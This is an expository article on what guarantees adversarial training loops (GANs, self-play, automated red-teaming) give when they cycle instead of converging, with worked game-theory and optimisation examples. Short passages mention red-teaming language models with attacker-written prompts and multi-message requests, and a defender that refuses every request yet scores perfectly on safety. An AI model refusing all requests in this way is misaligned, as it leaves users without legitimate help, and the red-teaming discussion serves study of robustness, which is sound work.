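# What guarantees survive adversarial training loops that cycle without converging

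## What would an attacker-defender training loop guarantee if it converged?

Many machine-learning systems are trained by competition. An attacker, which may be a second model or a search algorithm, looks for inputs on which a defender fails. Engineers retrain the defender on those inputs, then repeat the process with the updated defender. Adversarial training, self-play and automated red-teaming are all versions of this loop. When time or money runs out, the engineers stop and deploy a checkpoint (a copy of the defender saved during training), usually the last one.

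Game theory supports calling a defender safe after long adversarial training if the training loop has converged to an equilibrium. Real loops often cycle or keep changing instead, which makes it much less clear how safe the last checkpoint is. Most of the weaker guarantees for these loops are attempts to recover part of what an equilibrium would have guaranteed.

### The game

Call the defender d and the attack a, and let the loss L(d, a) measure how badly d does against a. The attacker wants the loss high and the defender wants it low. One side's gain is exactly the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. The loop is an attempt to solve

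> min over d, max over a, of L(d, a)

Solving the min-max problem means finding, for each possible defender, the attack in the attack set that does the most damage, then choosing the defender for which that damage is smallest. Whoever sets up the game decides which attacks the set contains.

Very different systems fit the formula. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) sets a generator that makes fake data against a discriminator that learns to tell fake data from real data. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) describes self-play, in which a game-playing agent repeatedly learns to beat its own latest copy. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry et al., 2017) trains image classifiers against an algorithm that makes tiny changes to each picture to cause a mistake. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play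 Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu et al., 2025), one language model both writes hostile prompts and answers them.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through in full. Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. The table gives the defender's loss.

| Defender plays | Attacker plays rock | Attacker plays paper | Attacker plays scissors |
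|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Paper | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scissors | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. If the defender always plays rock, the attacker's best response is paper, and the defender loses 1 every round. The same loss follows from any other fixed move. A defender who picks each move at random with probability 1/3 has an average loss of 0 whatever the attacker does, because every column of the table sums to zero. If the attacker mixes the same way, the defender's average loss is also 0 whatever the defender does. Neither side can gain by changing alone, so the pair of mixtures is a Nash equilibrium. The loss at equilibrium, here 0, is the value of the game, written v. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value if both players may randomise, and that the value is the same whichever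 side commits to its mixture first.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. For a defender, it is the loss against a best-responding attacker, minus v. "Always rock" has exploitability 1, the worst possible in this game, and the one-third mixture has 0. Some authors average the figure over both players, so published numbers are not always comparable. The measure is harsh. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a thesis, points out that a strong chess program with one hidden losing line gets the same score as a program that always resigns.

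If both players start with rock and learn by switching to the best response to the other's last move, both go to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and so on forever. Each update is an improvement against the opponent's previous move, but the defender's exploitability is 1 at every step. *StratFormer* (2026), a study of agents that adapt to their opponents at poker, warns more generally that a best response can itself become highly exploitable when the model of the opponent is wrong. If the sequence stopped changing, the two strategies would be best responses to each other, and therefore an equilibrium, but in this game it can't stop.

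Exploitability depends on what the engineers deploy from the same training run. The latest checkpoint always plays the same move and has exploitability 1. A mixture of checkpoints, which picks one saved copy at random at the start of each game and uses it throughout, plays each move a third of the time and has exploitability 0. The draw must stay secret, because an attacker who learns which copy is in use faces a fixed move again.

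Averaging the moves in a cycle does not always give an equilibrium strategy. It does in rock-paper-scissors because of the game's symmetry, but *Search in Imperfect Information Games* gives a two-move game where it doesn't. The defender's loss is 1 if both sides play A, 4 if both play B, and −2 if they differ. The equilibrium defender plays A two-thirds of the time and has an expected loss of 0 against either attack. When each side best-responds to the other's last move, play cycles through four pairs of moves, and the defender spends half its time on each move. Against that mixture, an attacker who always plays B causes an average loss of (−2 + 4)/2 = 1 per round, compared with 0 at equilibrium.

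Changing the learning rule fixes this. In fictitious play, each side best-responds to the average of everything the other has played so far, and in zero-sum games the two averages provably approach the set of equilibria. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves that in some games with a range of equilibria, the average never settles on a single one, however the players break ties. This doesn't hurt the defender, because its average strategy still gets ever closer to the set of equilibria, so that strategy's exploitability still shrinks to zero.

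### Protection against attacks that nobody has played

Suppose the loop has reached an equilibrium, with defender d₀ and attacker a₀. The guarantee takes two lines.

The attacker gains nothing by switching from a₀, and L(d₀, a₀) is the value v, so L(d₀, a) ≤ L(d₀, a₀) = v for every a in the attack set.

The argument holds whether or not a appeared in training. It doesn't depend on the loop's history at all, which is why convergence would be so valuable. No other defender could guarantee a loss below v, because any d the engineers chose instead would have a loss of at least v against a₀ alone.

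Goodfellow and colleagues show that at the optimum of the generative adversarial network game, the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly. No discriminator, whether or not it was used in training, can then tell real data from generated data better than chance.

The bound v may be high. If the attack set contains something no defender can withstand, the equilibrium defender is only the least bad one available. If the defender is a mixture, the bound applies to its average loss, so its loss in a single round can exceed v. For example, the ideal rock-paper-scissors player still loses one round in three on average.

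### What the guarantee depends on

Mądry and colleagues begin their method by specifying the set of attacks a classifier must withstand. In their case, the attacker may change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. A low worst-case loss would guarantee that no such change fools the classifier, but it would guarantee nothing about a rotated picture. Similarly, a training game limited to single prompts leaves out attackers who spread a forbidden request over several innocent-looking messages.

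The guarantee also concerns the score, which may be a poor stand-in for what people want. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) shows that in a game that scores only safety on malicious requests, a defender that refuses every request gets a perfect score and forms an equilibrium with any best-responding attacker. The loop could therefore converge as the theorem requires and still produce a useless model. Designers can change the game to rule this out. Liu and colleagues mix in harmless prompts that look dangerous and let the attacker win by provoking a refusal. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its red-teaming model GPT-Red against defenders that earn reward for finishing their tasks as well as for resisting attacks. Even with such changes, the equilibrium theorem that Liu and colleagues prove guarantees only that a reward model would judge the replies safe. If the reward model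 rates some kind of harmful reply as safe, the equilibrium defender can still give it.

Image classification has a less obvious version of the problem. The goal is a low error rate, but an answer changes from right to wrong in a jump, so gradient methods, which improve a model by following slopes, can't minimise the error directly. Training therefore replaces it with a smooth substitute. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this substitution a fundamental flaw. It proves that keeping any guarantee about the error itself requires the attacker and defender to optimise different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

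Finally, the equilibrium has to be global. Neural networks learn by small steps, so a pair of networks may stop changing simply because no small step helps either side. The first line of the proof then holds only for attacks close to a₀, and a quite different attack may do far more damage. The two-line argument needs an attacker that has searched the whole attack set, but as Mądry and colleagues say of attacks on classifiers, nobody can be certain that a given attack has found the worst case. Even a local equilibrium can be hard to find. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that for general loss functions, any algorithm may need a number of evaluations exponential in the size of the problem to find a point where neither side has a small step that helps it appreciably. This is a worst-case result, and a particular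 training run may do much better.

### Three ways of not converging

A training loop can fail to converge in several ways, with different consequences for the defender. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) write in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that the dynamics of plain self-play "generally cycle, diverge or exhibit chaotic behavior".

Cycling means returning to earlier strategies, exactly or nearly, as in rock-paper-scissors. The defender loses an older defence as it learns a new one, so the old attack works again. Play can keep cycling for a long time even when its average is close to equilibrium. *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games* (2013) reports an experiment in which twelve groups of people played 300 rounds each. Overall, they chose the three moves 36, 32 and 32 per cent of the time, very near the equilibrium mixture, but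 the groups' play circled this mixture about once every 34 rounds, with no sign of the cycling dying out.

A loop may also take the players further from equilibrium with each lap. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) studies rock-paper-scissors with altered payoffs, where players gradually move towards the best reply. With some payoffs, play converges to the equilibrium from every starting point. In the games the paper calls "outward cycling", play circles forever unless it starts at the equilibrium. More training doesn't help a defender in a loop like this, and an early checkpoint may be less exploitable than a late one.

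Some loops keep finding new strategies. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if every agent has a strength rating and the higher-rated agent always does better. In such a game, each new copy produced by self-play would beat all the earlier ones, and if the game were rich enough, this improvement might never end. The last checkpoint would be the best so far, but it would have no performance bound against the next attacker the loop would have built. In a nontransitive game, where A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, an agent that beats the latest opponent may still lose to earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the symmetric kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they remark that few games are purely one or the other. A real loop can therefore improve and cycle at the same time.

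### Kinds of assurance

Without the equilibrium guarantee, people rely on other reasons to trust a checkpoint, and these reasons support different conclusions about attacks the model has never encountered.

A worst-case bound covers every attack in the attack set, as the equilibrium argument does. In small games, a computer can find this bound by calculating the exact best response. Rudolph and colleagues do this in under two minutes for games with millions of distinct decision points. Nobody can list all the prompts that might reach a language model, so any worst-case bound would have to come from a proof about the model, which may not be possible.

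If 1,000 attacks drawn independently at random from a fixed source all fail, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than about 0.3 per cent of that source's attacks would succeed. This statistical bound covers unseen attacks from the same source, but not attacks that an adversary chooses deliberately. If one attack in a thousand works, an adversary can look for it and then use it every time.

Even a long record of passed tests shows only that the defender withstood the attacks somebody tried, and its worst case may still be unknown. Mądry and colleagues ran their attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the losses it reached clustered tightly with no outliers. They took this as good evidence that attacks of the same type would do no better, but said it did not rule out isolated points with much higher loss. Test results also become less informative as models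 improve. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

The most informative entry in such a record comes from a new attacker trained against the frozen final defender. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) trains an eavesdropper and a detector in turns on a system for sharing secret keys, freezes the last detector, and then trains a new eavesdropper to evade it. Any damage the new eavesdropper does is a lower limit on the detector's worst-case loss. If it fails, the worst case remains unknown, because a better-trained attacker might have succeeded.

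## Why do GANs circle, and what can be said of one that has not settled?

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are useful for studying loops that don't converge, because the smallest has only two parameters and its behaviour takes a few lines of algebra to work out.

A GAN's generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into data, usually an image. Its discriminator receives an image x, real or generated, and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is real. The generator is the defender and the discriminator is the attacker, so the attack set contains every discriminator that the chosen network can represent. The loss is

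> L = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images

Against a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the probability densities of the real and generated data. The loss is then −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by matching the distribution of the real data exactly, which is the equilibrium Goodfellow and colleagues described. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, a survey by Manisha and Gujar (2018), explains that the accompanying convergence proof assumes the networks can represent any distribution and the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update. In practice, networks have finitely many parameters, and engineers usually train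 the discriminator for only a few steps between generator updates.

### The Dirac-GAN

In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) reduce the game to one parameter per player. They call this game the Dirac-GAN because all the real data sit at the number 0, and a distribution concentrated on a single point is a Dirac distribution. The generator always outputs the number θ. The discriminator is a straight line with slope ψ that gives any number x the score ψx, and a high score means that x is probably fake. Apart from a constant, the loss is f(ψθ), where f is an increasing function. In the original GAN, f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)), so f′(0) = 1/2. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0.

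The generator moves down the slope of the loss and the discriminator moves up it. With infinitely small steps, this gives

> rate of change of θ = −ψ f′(ψθ)
>
> rate of change of ψ = θ f′(ψθ)

Training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The generated number is positive, so the discriminator's slope ψ rises, which pushes θ down towards 0. When θ reaches 0 the generator is perfect, but ψ is at its largest, so θ keeps falling below 0. The slope then falls, and once it turns negative it pushes θ back up.

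The two players never get any closer to equilibrium. The squared distance from it is θ² + ψ², and its rate of change is

> 2θ · (−ψ f′(ψθ)) + 2ψ · (θ f′(ψθ)) = 0

The pair therefore moves round a circle forever, at whatever distance it started.

A more general method, which also works for large networks, is to approximate the equations near equilibrium by a linear system, described by a matrix called the Jacobian. The real parts of its eigenvalues determine whether a small displacement shrinks (negative) or grows (positive), and the imaginary parts determine how fast it rotates. For the Dirac-GAN, the rows of the matrix are (0, −f′(0)) and (f′(0), 0), so the eigenvalues are ±f′(0)i. These are purely imaginary, so in this approximation a displacement rotates without shrinking. The conserved quantity also rules out the very slow convergence that is sometimes possible when the real parts are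 zero.

### Real training takes finite steps

Computers don't take infinitely small steps, and the size and order of the steps change the outcome. The arithmetic is easiest in the linear case, f(t) = t. If both players update at the same moment with step size η, then θ becomes θ − ηψ and ψ becomes ψ + ηθ. The new squared distance is

> (θ − ηψ)² + (ψ + ηθ)² = (1 + η²)(θ² + ψ²)

Each step takes the pair further out. At η = 0.1 the squared distance grows by 1 per cent a step and doubles in about 70 steps, a little more than one lap. Smaller steps only slow this growth. At η = 0.01 the squared distance grows by about 6.5 per cent a lap, compared with 87 per cent at η = 0.1. The same problem occurs with more parameters. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) notes that simultaneous updates fail to converge on every bilinear problem, meaning every game whose loss is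 linear in each player's parameters separately.

Suppose instead that the generator moves first and the discriminator responds to the new θ. Then θ² − ηθψ + ψ² stays constant from step to step. For any η below 2 this describes an ellipse, so alternating updates orbit the equilibrium without spiralling in or out.

*Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference by showing that the finite steps closely follow the smooth path of a game with slightly altered losses. With simultaneous updates, the alteration rewards each player for making the other's gradient steeper, which drives both away from the flat point where they would rest. Alternating updates weaken that reward for the player that moves second.

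All three patterns of motion also appear with real images, at least in a very simple model. In *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained a one-layer GAN on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The generator could only add a fixed shift to random noise. When training started near equilibrium, simultaneous updates spiralled outward, alternating updates settled into a stable cycle, and a method that takes a trial step before each real one converged.

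Deep GANs also rotate during training. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, computed the largest Jacobian eigenvalues of GANs trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with two different losses, and found large imaginary parts in every case. Most of the real parts indicated attraction, so these networks were mostly spiralling towards a resting point rather than orbiting it. The Dirac-GAN therefore captures the rotation but understates the attraction.

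Mescheder and colleagues attribute the missing pull to the shape of the data. Natural images probably occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. Even when the generator is perfect, the loss doesn't stop the discriminator from having a steep slope at right angles to that sheet, which pushes the generator off it. Earlier work proved local convergence for data spread smoothly through the whole space, where this can't happen.

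### Adding friction

The remedy is to penalise the discriminator for being steep. Mescheder and colleagues add a term, now usually written R₁, equal to γ/2 times the average squared slope of the discriminator on real data. A sister penalty, R₂, does the same on generated data. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so both come to γψ²/2, and the discriminator's equation gains an extra −γψ that works like friction. The eigenvalues become

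> −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

For any γ above zero, both real parts are negative. With the original loss and γ = 0.2, the eigenvalues are roughly −0.1 ± 0.49i, and the pair spirals inward, with its distance from equilibrium falling by about 70 per cent on each lap. At γ = 1 the rotation disappears. Raising γ further slows the return to equilibrium. At γ = 2 the slower eigenvalue is only −0.13, compared with −0.5 at γ = 1.

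The slope that the penalty targets matters as much as the penalty's strength. WGAN-GP, a popular earlier method, pulls the discriminator's slope towards 1 instead of 0. This pushes the discriminator to keep a slope even when the generator is already perfect, and Mescheder and colleagues show that WGAN-GP doesn't converge on the Dirac-GAN. It has nevertheless produced good images in practice, which is a first sign that a GAN can produce good images without converging.

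For GANs in general, Mescheder and colleagues prove that training with R₁ or R₂ converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough. The theorem assumes that some setting of the generator reproduces the data exactly, and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from it.

Researchers still test new remedies on the same toy problem. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) adds a penalty that pulls the generator towards a running average of its own past parameters, and proves that this also makes every real part negative. *Controlled-Minimax* (2026) uses feedback from control theory, and reports that it also removed the oscillations from StyleGAN2-ADA, a large image generator.

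### R3GAN and the limits of a local proof

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) presents R3GAN, the best-known recent attempt to build a practical GAN on this theory, as a simple baseline without the usual collection of tricks. Its relativistic loss, f(D(generated) − D(real)), scores each generated image against a real one. Under the classic loss, a generator can do well by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake, and it may then leave out whole categories of the data. Pairing each generated image with a real one in effect puts a boundary near every real image.

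On the Dirac-GAN, the relativistic loss has the same gradients as the classic one, so training circles too. Huang and colleagues prove that adding either R₁ or R₂ gives local convergence, under assumptions close to those of Mescheder and colleagues. They tested the theory on StackedMNIST, a dataset of images that each combine three handwritten digits. It has 1,000 equally common combinations, or modes, so a classifier can count how many the generator produces.

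| Loss | Penalties | Modes found (of 1,000) | Divergence from the true mix (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Classic | R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R₁ only | training diverged | – |
| Classic | R₁ only | training diverged | – |

In the two bottom rows, training with R₁ alone diverged early, even though R₁ is enough for the local theorem. Changing γ anywhere from 0.1 to 100 didn't stabilize the relativistic version. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that a new network starts far from equilibrium, where a penalty on real images does little to control the discriminator on generated ones. The theorem is correct, but the training run never reached the region it covers. Nobody knows how large that region is for a real network, so an engineer can't check whether a given run has entered it.

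R3GAN, which uses both penalties and a modern network design, produces good results. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares summary statistics of real and generated images after a pretrained network has processed them; lower is better. R3GAN scored 2.75 on 256-pixel photographs of faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, and 1.96 on CIFAR-10. These scores are averages over many images, and a low FID can hide a lack of variety. Recall estimates how much of the range of real images the generator covers. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL has a slightly better FID of 1.85, but its recall is 0.47, compared with R3GAN's 0.57.

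Training became unstable again with larger models. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) used the relativistic loss with approximate forms of both penalties and reached an FID of 2.18 on 256-pixel ImageNet images, a record for single-step generators. But when they enlarged the networks and kept the same learning rate, training often diverged, so they had to lower the rate in proportion to the network's width. The theorems assume a "small enough" learning rate, which engineers have to find again for each design.

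### Good generators that are not at equilibrium

Even a GAN that has stopped moving may not be at an equilibrium. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) gives a simple case in which no equilibrium exists. The real data follow a bell curve, and a restriction on the generator keeps its bell curve narrower. The best discriminator then rates points far from the centre as more likely to be real, so the generator gains by shifting its whole output to one side, and the discriminator must change in response. Such restrictions are common in practice, but they don't always remove the equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar also describe a mismatched pair that has one.

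They then tested three standard kinds of GAN on two datasets. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator alone for another 10,000. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered its loss. In all six runs the loss fell rapidly, while the generator's pictures degenerated completely. The generator could therefore easily exploit the final discriminator, which was useful for training only while it kept adapting.

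Berard and colleagues found something similar by examining the curvature of each player's loss. Their trained generators made good images but sat at saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The pair is stable only while both players keep learning. A generator sliding off a saddle would normally keep going, but the discriminator reacts to the slide and turns the saddle round, much as a ball can stay in the middle of a saddle that spins fast enough.

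How much this matters depends on which player engineers deploy, and for a GAN it is nearly always the generator. Its user doesn't need a full equilibrium. If the discriminator were a true best response, the current loss would be the most that any discriminator in the attack set could achieve, even if the generator could still improve. Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiment doesn't rule this out, because it tests only whether the generator could improve. Berard and colleagues looked at both players, and in one of their CIFAR-10 models the discriminator was at a saddle point too, so it wasn't even a local best response. In the other models the discriminator may have been a best response, though perhaps only a local one.

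### What a discriminator of limited size can miss

Even if the discriminator is the best one its network allows, the generator may still be far from the real data. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows this by noting that a network with p parameters can make only a limited number of essentially different comparisons. With a large enough sample of real images, every discriminator of that size has nearly the same average output on the sample as on the full distribution. A generator that produced only those images would therefore escape detection by all of them. The number of images it needs grows roughly as p log p / ε², where ε is the largest advantage that any discriminator keeps. Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because the limit is its size.

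The same counting argument also gives a guarantee that doesn't require the loop to converge. With a training set of about that many images, the best discriminator's advantage on the training data is within ε of its advantage on the full distribution. Arora and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this holds for every generator the loop produces, unless the run is astronomically long. So if no discriminator of the given size can separate a checkpoint's output from the training images, none can do much better at separating it from real images outside the training set.

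Two things keep this from being a practical certificate. It requires the best discriminator, which training may not find, and it requires more images than most projects have. For example, R3GAN's discriminator for faces has about 23 million parameters, and its dataset holds 70,000 photographs, so the bound doesn't apply there unless an unspecified constant in the theorem is very small.

Arora and colleagues also prove that a mixture of generators, about as many as those images, can keep every discriminator of the given size from doing much better than chance. They warn that ordinary training may not find such a mixture. In their experiments, a mixture of five did better than a single GAN of about the same total size, scoring 7.72 against 7.34 on an automatic measure of quality and variety.

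### Looking for duplicates

The theorem does not establish whether real GANs have this lack of variety. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) devised a test based on the birthday paradox, the fact that 23 people are enough for a better-than-even chance that two share a birthday. A source of N equally likely images starts to repeat after roughly √N draws. The tester generates a batch of s images, has a computer pick the 20 most similar pairs, and checks by eye whether any are duplicates. If about half of all batches contain a duplicate, the generator has in effect no more than about s² different images.

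For a standard GAN trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, batches of 400 images were enough to find duplicates, which implies fewer than 160,000 distinct faces, less variety than in the training set. The duplicates weren't copies of training photographs, so the usual check for memorisation would have missed the problem. A different design needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million faces. On CIFAR-10, one of the best generators of the time repeated a car within 50 images, which implies about 2,500 distinct cars, compared with 6,000 in the dataset. When Arora and Zhang enlarged only the discriminator, variety grew nearly in proportion to its size before levelling off. They call this a crude first test, but the result fits the theory. These models date from 2017, so the figures don't necessarily apply to R3GAN.

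If a generator produces one picture a tenth of the time and is endlessly varied otherwise, a batch of 20 will probably contain a duplicate, and the test's s² estimate will be far too low, though the repetition is still a fault worth finding. More seriously, a generator could pass the test by producing millions of different faces, even if it never produced one with glasses.

### Testing a frozen generator

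A more direct test is to train a fresh attacker against the finished generator. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes one way to do this. The tester takes real images that were not used to train the GAN, trains a new discriminator on half of them together with generated images, and scores it on the other half and on newly generated images. As with any fresh attacker, success sets a lower limit on the worst case, which here is how well the best possible discriminator could do, although the limit is subject to sampling error. If the new discriminator fails, the worst case remains unknown.

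Random sampling gives firmer results for a generator than for most defenders, because the operator usually draws the input at random and no adversary chooses it. Arora and Zhang found the same noise pattern in 43 of 900 generated pictures of bedrooms, so with 95 per cent confidence the true rate for that generator is between about 3.5 and 6.5 per cent. This range holds however unstable the training was, but not if someone else can choose the input.

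All of these tests work even if the loop has not settled. In the Dirac-GAN, the training loop never converges, but θ passes through 0 twice on every lap. A copy of the generator saved at either point matches the data exactly, so no discriminator can tell the two apart. A test of that copy would show the match, but the result would not apply to a copy saved a quarter of a lap later, when the generator is farthest from the data.

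## Can a better training algorithm make the loop converge?

Mescheder and colleagues stopped the Dirac-GAN from circling by adding a penalty to the discriminator's loss. Engineers can instead keep the loss and change how each player learns from it. This makes training converge in games with well-behaved losses, and theorists know a good deal about how fast. Neural networks don't have well-behaved losses, and proofs published in 2026 make it very unlikely that any method can quickly find even a weak kind of resting point in every game without them.

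### Careful learners still circle

Players who best-respond to the last move in rock-paper-scissors jump from one fixed move to the next, but *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that players who change their strategies much more gradually also cycle. It studies a family of rules called follow-the-regularized-leader. Each player keeps a running total of how well each move would have done so far and chooses moves at random, favouring those with the highest totals. In multiplicative weights, the best-known of these rules, a move's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total. Under any of these rules, a player does at least as well on average in the long run as the best single fixed strategy would have done, whatever the opponent does.

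The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with finitely many moves and an equilibrium in which both players use every move with positive probability. It assumes that the players adjust their strategies continuously rather than in discrete steps. Under these conditions, from almost every starting point, the pair of strategies returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This property is called Poincaré recurrence.

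The proof relies on a quantity that never changes. For multiplicative weights in rock-paper-scissors, this amounts to the product of all six probabilities, three for each player. A winning player concentrates on the moves that work, so the product of that player's three probabilities falls. The loser's product rises by the same factor, because one side's gain is the other's loss. At equilibrium all six probabilities are 1/3 and their product is 1/729, the highest possible value. If the attacker starts there but the defender starts with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the product is 1/864 and stays there, so the pair can never reach equilibrium.

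The conserved quantity also stops any probability from shrinking to zero, which keeps the motion within a bounded region. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that play comes back by tracking the differences between each player's running totals. A small cloud of starting points in the space of these differences may stretch and bend, but its volume stays the same. Because the cloud also can't leave a bounded region, it must eventually overlap places it has already been.

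The theorem doesn't give a useful limit on how long a return takes, so a real training run might end long before the first return.

Players gradually abandon any moves that no equilibrium uses and keep cycling among the rest. These rules can converge only when the game has a single equilibrium in which each side always plays one fixed move. Computers also take finite steps, which can make the problem worse. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) notes that several versions of multiplicative weights and gradient descent-ascent may diverge or enter a limit cycle.

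### Looking one step ahead

The players circle because each responds to the opponent's current position, although the opponent is about to move. The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, corrects for this. Both players take a trial step and compute their gradients at the new position. They then return to the original position and take the real step using the gradients from the trial step.

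The linear version of the Dirac-GAN shows the effect. Its loss is L = xy, where x is the defender's number and y the attacker's. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with step size 0.1, one extragradient step is

> trial step: x′ = 1 − 0.1 × 0 = 1 and y′ = 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
>
> real step: x = 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 and y = 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The squared distance from equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.9901, whereas a plain simultaneous step would have stopped at the trial position and raised it to 1.01. In general, an extragradient step of size η multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. At η = 0.1, about 70 extragradient steps halve the squared distance, while the same number of plain steps doubles it.

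Extragradient needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The optimistic gradient method, which Popov introduced in 1980, avoids the second computation by reusing the gradient from the previous trial step to make the next trial step.

The convergence proofs for both methods cover convex-concave games. In these, the loss is bowl-shaped in the defender's parameters for any fixed attack, and dome-shaped in the attacker's parameters for any fixed defender. A loss that is linear in each player's parameters counts as both, so xy qualifies. So does every finite zero-sum game in which the players choose probabilities over their moves, including rock-paper-scissors.

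### How fast the last checkpoint improves

Theorists distinguish between the average of all the strategies in a run and the last iterate, which is the pair of strategies at the current step. The average can approach equilibrium even while play cycles forever, but it is awkward to deploy. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, note that averaging is easy for a table of probabilities, but that it isn't clear how to average strategies stored in neural networks. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, notes that players who keep learning while deployed need a guarantee on their current strategies.

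The usual measure of convergence is the duality gap, the sum of what the two players could each gain by switching to a best response. For extragradient in convex-concave games, the gap of the averaged iterates shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps, which *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (2026) describes as the optimal rate. The last iterate converges more slowly, but its exact rate remained open for decades. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) proved a rate of 1/√T for both extragradient and optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which neither can beat in the worst case. Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel (2022), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, proved a matching rate for the optimistic method with a different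 measure of error.

Some games allow much faster convergence. If the objective is strongly convex for the minimizing player and strongly concave for the maximizing player, the last iterate's error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Fasoulakis and colleagues prove something similar for finite zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, using a version of extragradient with a long trial step and a short real one. But the factor depends on the game and may be very close to 1.

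All these rates assume that each player sees its full gradient, which in a finite game means knowing how every move would have done. Fiegel and colleagues study players who see only the payoff of the move they made. They prove that the last iterate then can't converge faster than about T^(−1/4), while the average iterate can still converge at T^(−1/2).

The proof uses a game with two attacks and two defences. The table shows the defender's average loss, where ε is a small positive or negative number that neither player knows.

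| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Defence 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The defender's equilibrium mixture depends on ε, but the attacker's equilibrium strategy is to choose each attack half the time, whatever ε is. When the attacker plays this way, both defences have an average loss of exactly 1/2, so the defender cannot learn ε from its results. The defender can learn about ε only if the attacker moves away from equilibrium for a while. That is acceptable if only the players' average strategies have to be near equilibrium, but last-iterate convergence requires both players to be near equilibrium in every late round.

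*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference disappears if each player also sees the opponent's move. The table below gives the rates and how many times longer training must run to reduce the gap tenfold.

| What each player sees | Average | Last iterate |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, using extragradient | 1/T (10 times) | T^(−1/2) (100 times) |
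| Own payoff only | T^(−1/2) (100 times) | T^(−1/4) (10,000 times) |
| Own payoff and opponent's move | T^(−1/2) (100 times) | T^(−1/2) (100 times) |

The T^(−1/4) rate is for a guarantee that holds with high probability. For the expected gap, the best possible rate is T^(−1/3).

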